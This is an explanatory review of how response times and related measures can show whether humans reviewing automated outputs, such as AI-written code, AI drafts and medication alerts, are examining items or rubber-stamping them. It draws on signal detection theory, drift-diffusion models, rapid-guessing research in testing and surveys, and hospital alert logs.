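# Response time as evidence of attention or rubber-stamping in human review of automated outputs

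## Why a fast approval can mean two different things

In human review of automated outputs, a person approves or rejects what a machine has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, programmers review code that AI agents wrote, and doctors respond to warnings from prescribing software. The reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Someone therefore has to find out whether the reviewer is really checking. Response time is tempting evidence because the software usually logs it already.

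A reviewer might approve two code changes in three seconds each. The first corrects a misspelled word in a comment, and the reviewer reads it and sees that it is right before approving it. The second rewrites forty lines of a payment system, and the reviewer approves it without reading any of them, but the log records both approvals in the same way.

Only the payment approval is rubber-stamping, which means approving an item without an examination that could have led to rejection. Three seconds would have been enough to notice a new mistake in the spelling correction, but no fault in the payment code could have changed the outcome. A person can also rubber-stamp slowly, since the definition doesn't depend on speed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each receive the same AI-drafted brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against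 the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads every word of the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Reading the draft alone could hardly have exposed the errors, because the correct figures were in the filings.

Skipping the check can still be sensible. In Lijo's model, checking takes more time than it saves once the share of faulty drafts falls below κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there, c is the time lost when a fault gets through and R is the time needed to repair one. With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the break-even point is about 0.85%. Approving drafts unread below that rate is still rubber-stamping, but it is defensible. The rate is hard to establish, however. Lijo calculates that showing it to be under 0.85%, with 95% confidence, requires checking 352 consecutive drafts and finding no faults.

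### Four ways to time a review

Much confusion about review times arises because different measures start and stop at different points. Suppose a programmer submits a change at 9:00. A colleague opens it at 11:30, reads for two minutes, takes a ten-minute phone call, reads for one more minute and approves it at 11:43. The queue latency, from submission to recorded decision, is two hours and 43 minutes. The response time, from when the item appears to the reviewer until the reviewer decides, is 13 minutes. The active review time, the part of the response time the reviewer spends looking at the item or working on it, is three minutes.

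If the colleague decides forty items in an eight-hour day, the throughput average (total working time divided by the number of items decided) is 12 minutes. That average need not match the time spent on any item. The colleague could have approved thirty-five items in three seconds each and examined the other five for just over an hour and a half each.

Meta (2022) built this distinction into its measurements. Its "Time In Review" counts the hours that a code change spends waiting for a reviewer to act. In early 2021 the median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of reviews took much longer, and engineers with long waits were less satisfied. Meta wanted to shorten the waits but worried that pressure for speed would encourage rubber-stamping. It therefore added a second measure, "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change, which it expected to fall if rubber-stamping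 increased.

That reasoning is sound for comparing similar changes, which is how Meta meant to use it in experiments. It is weaker for comparisons over time, because the changes vary. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of significant lines in the average human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in a year. If Eyeball Time per change had stayed level over that year, reviewers would have been spending about half as long on each significant line by the end of it.

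Adams and colleagues use a measure called "diff review wall time", which combines waiting time and reviewing time. Its median was 35% lower for changes that went through RADAR, Meta's system for automatically reviewing low-risk code, than for changes that people reviewed. The lower figure is a good sign for queues, but it isn't evidence of how closely anyone looked at the changes.

### Catching faults and rejecting sound work

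Judging a reviewer directly requires items already known to be faulty or sound. The catch rate is the share of faulty items the reviewer rejects or flags, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound items treated the same way. The catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault.

The invented counts below describe three reviewers who each see the same 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty.

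| Reviewer | Faulty items rejected (of 100) | Sound items rejected (of 900) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 144 | 84% | 16% | 84.0% |
| Reluctant to reject | 50 | 18 | 50% | 2% | 93.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

By overall accuracy, the person who approves everything beats the balanced reviewer, who catches 84 faults. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, avoids this trap by splitting performance into sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer requires before rejecting. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, which in the terms used here are:

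d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The balanced reviewer has a d′ of 1.99 and the reluctant one 2.05, so they are almost equally good at detecting faults. Nearly all the difference between their rows comes from their criteria, which are 0 and 1.03. The formulas don't work for the reviewer who approves everything, because z(0) is infinite. Analysts can adjust the counts slightly to get a finite answer, but no correction can show what that reviewer would have detected by looking.

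A negative c here means the reviewer rejects readily. The sign depends on which answer a researcher counts as positive, and in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative c means the person tends to accept an AI's recommendations.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for studying people who oversee AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to checking tasks in a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. *EduPanel* (2026) shows why both rates matter. It describes experts checking the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of the seeded errors, which the researchers had planted among the items, and flagged 10% of the correct outputs. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 1.1 and a c of roughly 0.7, so the experts could somewhat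 tell good output from bad but clearly tended to let things pass. They also did little when they disagreed with the AI, revising 21% of their own ratings where it was wrong and 17% where it was right.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite tendency, toward rejecting sound outputs, in an experiment where the reviewers were AI models. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and could always see the evidence against each error. The researchers varied how much detail each recommendation gave about how it had been checked, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the account of the checking. But in the most affected model, the false rejection rate rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most detailed one.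 Judged only on the errors it caught, even that model would have looked like an excellent reviewer. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced false rejections but did not eliminate them.

### Why speed and accuracy trade against each other

A person can usually judge a given item more accurately by taking longer. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces this pattern from insects to primates. Across different items, however, the relation often reverses. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, found that people judge clear images both faster and more accurately than faint ones. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment with AI recommendations about images in which each additional ten seconds spent on a first answer was associated with a 2.2 percentage point drop in accuracy. People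 probably took longer when they were unsure, so the extra time may not have harmed their answers.

The drift-diffusion model accounts for both patterns. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence, which each moment of looking moves slightly towards "approve" or "reject", with random noise added. The reviewer decides when the total reaches one of two boundaries. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) describes the model's four main parameters.

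The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the correct answer. It is higher when the item is clear and when the reviewer is skilled and attentive, and it works much like d′ in signal detection theory. Boundary separation, a, is the distance between the boundaries and represents caution. A reviewer with a large a needs more evidence to decide either way. The starting point represents bias. If the total begins near the "approve" boundary, the reviewer needs little evidence to approve and a lot to reject. Non-decision time is the time spent on everything except weighing evidence, such as taking in the words on the screen and moving a finger to the button. In laboratory tasks it is typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds.

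Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, manipulated these components separately. Harder material lowered the quality of the evidence, while telling people to be fast or accurate changed how much evidence they required. Response time depends on both, which makes it hard to interpret.

The arithmetic is short. Multiplying all the evidence parameters by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, as *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (2023) explains, so one can set the noise to 1. For a starting point midway between the boundaries, the formulas that Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give then become:

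accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Suppose a cautious reviewer with a = 2 and a hasty one with a = 1.22 each review an easy item with v = 3 and a hard one with v = 1.

| | Easy item (v = 3) | Hard item (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer (a = 2) | 0.33 s, 99.8% correct | 0.76 s, 88.1% correct |
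| Hasty reviewer (a = 1.22) | 0.19 s, 97.5% correct | 0.33 s, 77.2% correct |

The cautious reviewer on the easy item and the hasty reviewer on the hard item both average 0.33 seconds, but the cautious reviewer is wrong about once in 400 decisions and the hasty reviewer nearly once in four. The slower reviewer is more accurate on each item, though both reviewers are slower and less accurate on the hard item. An auditor who knows how hard the items were can compare reviewers on items of the same difficulty. An auditor who has only the times cannot tell whether a fast decision came from a cautious reviewer on an easy item or a hasty reviewer on a hard one.

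A long record of response times could help tell these two cases apart, but only to a degree. In the 0.33-second cells, the standard deviation is about 0.19 seconds for the cautious reviewer on easy items and about 0.26 seconds for the hasty reviewer on hard items. But the average and spread of the times give only two equations, and there are three unknowns once non-decision time is included. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) describes a simplified method that also needs the percentage of correct answers, so somebody has to know which approvals were right.

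Some AI researchers treat a quick choice as good evidence of a strong preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the same model to learn what people want from their choices between two options, in which a fast choice indicates that the person values one option much more than the other. That inference is reasonable when people attend to every pair and keep their caution steady, but both assumptions are in doubt when a reviewer is suspected of rubber-stamping.

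### A lean towards approval

The worked example assumed a reviewer with no initial bias towards approving or rejecting. In many settings, though, most automated output is sound, and reviewers come to expect that. Srivastava and colleagues also give formulas for an off-centre start, which show the effect of this expectation. If the cautious reviewer judges the same hard items (a = 2, v = 1) but the evidence starts three-quarters of the way towards approval, the average decision time on a sound item drops from 0.76 to 0.44 seconds, while on a faulty item it barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.79. The false rejection rate falls from 12% to 3%, and the catch rate from 88% to 64%.

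The reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones (d′ in signal detection theory) hardly changes, going from 2.4 to 2.2, but the reviewer now needs stronger evidence to reject an item, so the criterion c rises from 0 to about 0.7. If only one item in twenty is faulty, the reviewer is not only faster but also right more often, in 95% of decisions compared with 88% before. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed faults cause.

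*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes fitting the drift-diffusion model to people's decisions with AI and interpreting over-reliance as a shifted starting point, but it reports no fitted data. The closest result comes from Benk and Miller, who had 290 people judge whether a theme was present among sixteen words. People who received a plain AI recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, against 48.5 for people who explored the evidence with AI tools and got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the pattern of errors did. The group with recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working without AI, while the exploring group did not. The faster responses came with a change of criterion that could not have been identified from response time or overall accuracy.

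### What the model leaves out

Reviewing a contract takes much longer than the quick, single judgements that the drift-diffusion model describes. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists the model's conditions: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has one stage, the parameters stay constant and responses are fast. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers have extended the model to tasks lasting several seconds per decision. A reviewer who opens a second document, runs a test and returns to an earlier page is still well outside the model's range. Caution and difficulty should still be able to offset each other in the response times of longer tasks, but the particular numbers will not carry over.

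For longer checks, Lijo models review as a search. If a fault is present and the reviewer looks steadily with no idea where it is, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 1% of faults in three seconds, 63% in five minutes and 95% in fifteen. An expert who knows where faults tend to be has a smaller κ and needs less time. The right checking time also depends on how often the reviewer expects faults. Under the costs given earlier, someone who expects 10% of drafts to be faulty should check each for about 12 minutes, and someone who expects 1% should check each for about 50 seconds. Fifty seconds is a good choice if that expectation is right, but if 10% of drafts are faulty, the reviewer will miss a fault in more than eight of every hundred drafts.

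An approval given without looking is a separate process, because no evidence accumulates. Psychologists call a version of this fast guessing. Ratcliff and Kang (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects*, reanalysed an experiment in which twenty people judged the tilt of a striped patch under five levels of time pressure. Responses faster than 300 milliseconds were no better than chance. For all but one participant, the fastest response came at 31 milliseconds, too soon to be a reaction to the image. Ratcliff and Kang modelled each response as either a guess or a real decision. They estimated that guesses made up about 74% of responses under the most extreme pressure, 20% at the next level and none at the other three.

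Unlike those guesses, which can go either way, a rubber-stamping reviewer's unread responses are always approvals, so they pull both the catch rate and the false rejection rate towards zero. Someone who examines half the items and catches 90% of the faults among them has a catch rate of 45%. Someone who examines everything but is very reluctant to reject could have the same catch rate. Response times can help distinguish the two if the unread approvals are fast enough to form a separate cluster. A time threshold, which is a cut-off for responses too fast to reflect a real examination, can then pick them out. It will miss an unread approval if the reviewer opens the item and answers an email before approving it.

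## Tests and surveys: finding the responses that were too fast to be real

Educational testing has the most developed methods for inferring effort from time. Computerised tests log how long each student spends on each question, many students answer the same questions, and the testers know the right answers. An approval queue usually has timings but no repeated items or answer key, so only some of these methods apply.

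### Rapid guessing and response-time effort

Schnipke and Scrams (1997) studied high-stakes tests with tight time limits and saw that, as time ran out, some people answered questions too quickly to have considered them, which researchers call rapid guessing. *Testing the within state distribution in mixture models for responses* describes Schnipke and Scrams's model, which treats response times as a mixture of two states, rapid guessing and really trying to solve the question.

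Wise and Kong (2005) then found rapid guesses all the way through low-stakes tests, where students had enough time but little reason to try. They turned the idea into a score for each person, called response-time effort. Every question gets its own time threshold, and the score is the share of answers that took at least that long:

response-time effort = answers at or above their thresholds / all answers

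A student who answers 40 questions, six of them faster than the threshold, gets an effort score of 34/40, or 0.85. Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios (2021), in *Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort*, review evidence that these scores are very consistent within a test (a reliability of about 0.97) and agree with what students say about their own effort. The scores are also only modestly related to academic ability, although researchers still argue about that. This matters because a score that mainly picked out weak students would be a poor measure of effort.

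A rapid guess can come from someone who has looked at the question. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, include among rapid guessers people who glance at a question, see that they can't answer it and guess. A reviewer who opens a huge code change, realises it is beyond them and approves it anyway is doing much the same thing.

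### Where to put the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed number of seconds for every question. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* gives three seconds as a common rule of thumb, but notes that the right threshold depends on how much there is to read. Three seconds is long enough to answer a simple multiplication question but not to read a full page of text and answer a question about it.

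A second approach, the normative threshold, sets the cutoff at a percentage of the average time people take on the question, usually 10%, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. A question that takes 45 seconds on average gets a threshold of 4.5 seconds. One that takes three minutes gets 10 seconds, because 18 would exceed the maximum. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses the 10% rule because the rule seldom mislabels a real attempt as a guess, even though it misses some guesses.

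Wise and Kong set their thresholds by eye. They plotted the response times for each question and nearly always saw two peaks, one of them below 10 seconds. The dip between the peaks is a natural place to separate guesses from real attempts, but nobody wants to inspect thousands of charts. A mixture model finds the dip by calculation. The analyst takes the logarithm of each response time, which pulls in the long tail of slow answers, and fits two bell curves to the result:

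f(y) = π₁f₁(y) + π₂f₂(y)

Here y is the log response time, f₁ is the curve for fast answers, f₂ is the curve for slow ones, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of answers in each group. The threshold goes at the lowest point between the two peaks.

Another method uses the answer key to set the threshold. For each time t, the analyst calculates the share of correct answers among everyone who took t seconds or less. On a question with four options, that share should start near 25%, the result of blind guessing, and rise as t increases and includes more real attempts. The threshold is the time at which the share rises above 25%.

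### Checking the threshold against chance

Whatever method is used to set the threshold, researchers usually validate it by checking whether answers faster than the threshold are correct about as often as random guesses would be. Soland and colleagues applied this check to 7,826 questions, most with four options, from a reading test taken by 728,923 American schoolchildren. They raised the maximum threshold from the usual 10 seconds to 100 so that the maximum would not determine the results.

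| Method | Questions given a threshold | Typical threshold | Correct answers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of average time | 7,826 | Under 10 s | Often near 25%, but variable |
| 30% of average time | 7,826 | 20–30 s | About 45% |
| Mixture model | 7,597 | 20–30 s | About 45% |
| Accuracy rises above chance | 5,987 | Well under 10 s | About 25%, by design |

The 45% figure suggests that the two looser methods flagged many real attempts as guesses. This test adapts to each student's level, so students typically get about half their questions right. If the flagged answers were a mix of blind guesses at 25% and ordinary attempts at 50%, only about a fifth would be blind guesses. This estimate is rough because hurried attempts may well be less accurate than ordinary ones. A further problem with the mixture model is that, for most questions, three groups fitted the times better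 than two, and it isn't clear whether students in the middle group were trying.

Looser thresholds are still sometimes justified. Soland and colleagues describe a study by Wise and Kuhfeld (2020) of students who retook a test soon after a low-effort attempt. Correcting for answers under the 10% threshold removed about a third of the distortion in their first scores, while thresholds of 20% or 30% could remove two-thirds or more. Some of the answers that only the looser thresholds caught were probably half-hearted rather than blind guesses. Someone who wants to cancel a student's result, or accuse a reviewer of not reading, needs a strict threshold, but a looser one is suitable for estimating the average effort of a large group.

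Even the best threshold misclassifies some answers, because the fastest real answers overlap with the slowest guesses. Holopainen and colleagues measured this using simulated answers, so they knew which were guesses. In one set of simulations, 10% of the answers were guesses, and a typical guess took about 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a typical real answer. The best possible threshold misclassified 6% of all answers. Nearly all of those errors were guesses classified as real, so the threshold missed more than half of the guesses. When the typical guess took only 0.09 seconds, the best threshold misclassified 1.5% of answers. The error rate also depends on how widely guessing times vary, and they varied a great deal in these simulations, which used estimates from a real vocabulary test.

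The accuracy-based method also produced false alarms. In simulations with no guessing, it still set a plausible-looking threshold in 13.6% of cases, while the other four methods almost never did.

### Surveys, where no answer is wrong

Opinion surveys have no answer key, so researchers look for other signs that fast answers are careless. A common cut-off is two seconds per item. In *The Quick and the Careless*, Bowling, Huang and colleagues (2021) study an index that counts the questionnaire pages a person completes at under two seconds per item.

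One way to test a cut-off is to see whether fast answers contradict each other. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* examined 33,626 short questionnaires about students' moods. The median time was 3.9 seconds per item. Students who feel anxious should report feeling less relaxed, but in questionnaires completed at one second per item or less, the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). Only 44 questionnaires were that fast, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3.

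Checking for speed also missed most of the suspicious questionnaires in that data. In about 1.2% of all the questionnaires, roughly 400, the student gave almost the same rating to every item, and the ratings for "anxious" and "relaxed" rose and fell together. Even if this group included all 44 of the very fast questionnaires, some 360 others in it took longer than a second per item. A few of those students may have felt middling about everything, but probably not all of them.

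Attention-check questions are a more direct test. An instructed-response item tells people which answer to choose, and a bogus item makes an impossible claim, such as having been born on 30 February. But someone who picks at random from five options passes an instructed-response item one time in five, and a careful reader may take a bogus item as a joke and fail it. An instruction manipulation check hides an unusual request in the text before a question, so it is almost impossible to pass by luck.

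Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, used such a check to test response time as a measure of attention. In a German panel survey, the text before a question about leaving the European Union included a request to click on the panel's logo instead of answering. The logo normally does nothing, so nobody would have clicked on it without reading the request. The researchers varied the length of the text and recorded how long each person spent on the page. Faster people were much more likely to miss the request, but a fixed time cut-off was unsuitable on its own because it would have classed fast readers as inattentive. Attention also varied with age, gender and education, so deleting everyone who failed the check would have changed who the survey represented.

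In recent surveys, many of the people flagged for speed may have been paying attention. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), the median participant took 862 seconds and the fastest 5% took less than 407. Of the 108 people in that fastest group, 52 wrote at least one explanation or comment. A comment doesn't prove that someone read every question, but it does rule out clicking through without looking at anything. A percentile cut-off also flags the same share of people however carefully everyone worked. *A dataset on radical and extremist attitudes in Europe* sets its cut-off at 30% of the median time instead. It found no evidence that speed had harmed the quality of the answers, so the 154 fast respondents are marked in the data and each user can decide whether to exclude them.

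A failed attention check doesn't always mean that the respondent was inattentive. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), an instructed-response item flagged 41 people, but only eight had chosen a wrong option. The other 33 had left it blank, apparently because the survey software had failed to require an answer. The researchers also kept one participant whose completion time was suspiciously fast, because the written answers were coherent and on topic. Attention can also change within a session. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* reports that about 50% of participants passed the first attention check and 76% passed the third, and that many who failed the first two passed the last.

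Slow answers don't guarantee attention either. In *Racing the Clock*, Read, Wolters and Berinsky (2021) argue that sorting people into fast and attentive leaves out those who are slow and inattentive, perhaps because they are doing something else. They instead group people by the pattern of their times across many questions. Someone who spends about as long on a one-line question as on a long paragraph probably isn't reading either closely, however long they take in total.

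### The same three seconds on an easy and a hard item

Bayes' rule shows why a single cut-off works badly. It gives the probability that a fast response was rushed:

P(rushed | fast) = P(fast | rushed) × P(rushed) / P(fast)

Suppose that 30% of responses are rushed and that 80% of rushed responses take under three seconds, whatever the item. Attentive people sometimes answer that quickly too. They do so on 30% of easy items but only 1% of hard ones. Out of 1,000 responses to each kind of item, the counts would be:

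| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed and under 3 s | 240 | 240 |
| Attentive and under 3 s | 210 | 7 |
| Probability that a response under 3 s was rushed | 240/450 = 53% | 240/247 = 97% |

A response under three seconds is strong evidence of rushing on the hard item, but on the easy item such a response is only slightly more likely to be rushed than attentive. An auditor who treated every response that fast on the easy item as careless would wrongly accuse 210 attentive people. The easy item needs a lower threshold. If half of the rushed responses to it take under one second, and only 2% of the attentive ones do, then a response under one second has about a 91% probability of being rushed. This threshold would still miss the other half of the rushed responses.

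The result also depends on how common rushing is. In a more diligent group, where only 5% of responses are rushed, a response under three seconds has an 81% chance of being rushed on the hard item and a 12% chance on the easy one. A threshold that worked well for one team could therefore produce mostly false accusations in another, even if both reviewed the same items.

Test researchers can set a separate threshold for each question because many people answer it. Soland and colleagues required at least 100 responses per question and had to leave out about a third of the nearly 12,000 questions in their data. But most code changes or insurance claims go to only one or two reviewers, so an auditor would have to group similar items, perhaps by length and type, and hope that the items in each group are about equally difficult. Sorting by length alone would put a one-line change to a password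 check in the same group as a one-line change to a comment.

### Why accuracy cannot expose an unread approval

Review differs from testing in other ways too. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that response-time effort is intended for multiple-choice questions that a person must answer before moving on. Reviewers can often open several items at once, or leave one and return to it later. Students also don't usually know that the test is timing each answer, while reviewers who know their times are being checked can wait before pressing the button.

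The validation step is the most serious difficulty. A student who guesses blindly on a four-option question is right about 25% of the time, so the drop in accuracy reveals the guessing. Approving items unread causes no such drop when most of them are sound, as in the earlier example of the reviewer who approves everything.

Suppose a time threshold perfectly separates a reviewer's 1,000 unread approvals, all below it, from 1,000 real examinations, all above it. Each group contains 50 faulty items. The reviewer catches 90% of the faulty items they examine and wrongly rejects 6% of the good ones. The first row gives test figures for comparison.

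| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers that are correct | 25% | 50% |
| Review decisions that are correct | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Faulty items the reviewer rejects | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The unread approvals have slightly higher overall accuracy than the examined decisions, because the 57 false rejections outnumber the 45 faults caught. An auditor looking for the response time at which accuracy falls to the level of guessing would not find one, even though the threshold separates unread from examined decisions exactly.

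Holopainen and colleagues found a version of this failure in their simulations, where the accuracy-based method sometimes set a uselessly high threshold, longer than a typical real answer took. Nearly three-quarters of those cases came from two-option questions on which real attempts were right only about half the time, the same as guesses. The method relies on real attempts being more accurate than guesses, and in a queue of mostly sound items that difference is small or even reversed.

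Guesses on tests aren't always spread evenly across the options either. Holopainen and colleagues cite a study of four-option questions in which rapid guessers favoured the second option. They were right 33% of the time when the second option was correct and 14% of the time when the last option was correct. The bias can be much stronger in surveys. *More than just noise* describes a questionnaire in which one item told people to choose "Neutral". Of the 1,112 participants, 126 chose something else, and 122 of those chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". If they had picked at random from the four wrong options, only about 63 would have chosen either of those two. Approving outputs without reading them is the extreme case, since the answer is always yes.

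Some test questions ask for a written or constructed answer, which a person is very unlikely to guess. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* explains that analysts can set the chance level for these questions at zero and otherwise proceed as before. Auditors can treat faulty items in a review queue the same way, because a reviewer who approves without looking will never reject one. An auditor who knows which items are faulty should set the threshold at the response time where the catch rate starts to rise above zero.

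In an ordinary queue, though, nobody knows which approved items are faulty. Waiting for faults to surface later helps a little, but it misses those that nobody ever notices. Adding seeded errors to the queue is more reliable. Airports do this when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Even then, there may be few fast decisions on seeded errors to count. If a reviewer makes fast decisions on 15 seeded errors and approves all of them, the catch rate for fast decisions could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The seeded errors must also be ones that reviewers catch when they take their time, because an undetectable fault gives a catch rate of zero at any speed.

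## Medication alerts: measuring the seconds before an override

Hospital prescribing software checks the orders that clinicians enter and interrupts with a warning if, for example, the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug. The clinician can change or cancel the order, or can override the alert by dismissing it and continuing. Because the automated output is the warning, an inattentive clinician rejects it, whereas an inattentive code reviewer approves the output. Clinicians override most alerts, often within seconds, and the log doesn't show whether they read them, which is the same difficulty auditors face with code review.

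### From the pop-up to the click

Alert dwell time is the time from an alert's appearance to its dismissal. McDaniel and colleagues (2016) measured it for more than 100,000 alerts at an American children's hospital and found a median of 8 seconds, as summarized in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). Clinicians took 7 seconds over alerts that came up often and 11 seconds over alerts that appeared only once.

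Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The median was 2.4 seconds for hospital inpatients and 3.6 seconds for outpatients. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient alerts in under three seconds. The times depended on what the alert was about and on what it required the clinician to do:

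| Inpatient alerts | Median dwell time | Middle half of times |
|---|---|---|
| *By content* | | |
| Missing workflow data | 2.1 s | 1.4–3.2 s |
| Forgotten action | 2.2 s | 1.3–3.5 s |
| Billing and documentation | 2.6 s | 2.3–4.3 s |
| Patient safety | 5.2 s | 2.3–11.7 s |
| *By response* | | |
| Accept the alert | 2.2 s | 1.6–3.2 s |
| Type an answer or choose from a menu | 7.1 s | 4.2–15.0 s |

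Clinicians spent longer on safety alerts, but this may not mean that they slow down for the alerts that matter, because safety alerts were also rarer, perhaps harder to interpret, and more likely to require a typed answer or a changed order. Doctors spent about 175 seconds a month on alerts, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants spent about 130, mainly because the doctors saw more alerts.

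Elias and colleagues suspect that clinicians often acted out of habit when they closed an alert in under two seconds, but could not rule out that the clinicians recognised a familiar alert and made a real decision in that time.

### What the clock counts

A clinician may have less than two seconds to read an alert with a recorded dwell time of two seconds, depending on when timing starts. *A Tool to Retrieve Alert Dwell Time* measures from when the software generates the alert, while Elias and colleagues measure from when the alert appears on the screen. If the screen takes a second to load, a two-second dwell time under the first method includes only one second of reading time. Hospitals seldom track this delay, as Rubins, Wright and colleagues point out in *Importance of clinical decision support system response time monitoring*.

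The measured time also includes the seconds the clinician spends filling in the form at the end. Elias and colleagues suggest requiring several steps for critical alerts, which may make people think for longer. But some of the extra seconds will be spent typing, and a required reason is easy to fake. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), doctors said they often anticipate an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

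Interruptions distort the long times. Elias and colleagues dropped any dwell time over ten minutes, assuming the clinician had gone to do something else, but that cut-off leaves many shorter absences in the data. Suppose a doctor closes four alerts in 2, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and takes a nine-minute phone call while a fifth is open. The mean dwell time is 110 seconds, the median is 3 seconds, and the geometric mean (found by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back) is 7.6 seconds. The median and geometric mean describe a typical alert better than the mean does, but neither can recover how long the doctor looked at the fifth one.

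Logs can also combine several viewings of an alert into one total time. Chen, Cutrona and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, studied alerts that reminded cancer clinics to ask patients about smoking. A postponed alert came back after ten minutes, or sooner if someone reopened the patient's record. Over a whole visit, staff spent 52 seconds postponing the alert or 53 seconds completing it, so postponing saved almost no time. Clicks were also unreliable evidence of screening, since staff clicked to say they had done it in 55% of visits but recorded the results in only 32%.

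Software that detects which window is in front can remove from the measured response time some of the time an alert spends behind other windows. Eye tracking comes closer to measuring active review time, because a camera records where a person looks and for how long. It can show that a clinician never looked at the text, but a clinician can look at the words without taking them in. Eye trackers are also easier to use in a simulation than on a busy ward.

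A clinician's next action can be more informative than the response time. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) followed 616 alerts sent to doctors' inboxes rather than shown as interruptions. Doctors opened the patient's record immediately after 34% of the alerts. The other alerts stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds and a mean of 26. Some of those may have needed no further checking, but the display time alone could not have shown whether the doctor consulted the record.

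### Learning the alert or ceasing to read it

Dwell times usually fall as an alert becomes familiar. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, the median dwell time was 10 seconds for two months, then dropped to 6 and stayed there. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found a similar drop at a Singapore hospital for an alert about whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors took 5.9 seconds on average the first time they saw it and 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

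This was not a medication alert, but it is a good illustration of repetition. It returned whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until somebody ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. The 1,152 doctors in the study met it 66,049 times and dismissed it 91% of the time. Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit score, updated after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (response − old score)

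The response is coded as 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.40. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert.

The 2.4-second average includes only doctors who had seen the alert at least sixty times, and they may have been quicker from the start. When Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each doctor with their own earlier behaviour, the link between habit and dwell time was about half as strong as in an ordinary regression, and the evidence for it was weaker (P < 0.10). Even a clear link would not prove inattention, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient needs the catheter has reason to dismiss the same alert the next day and needs little time to do it.

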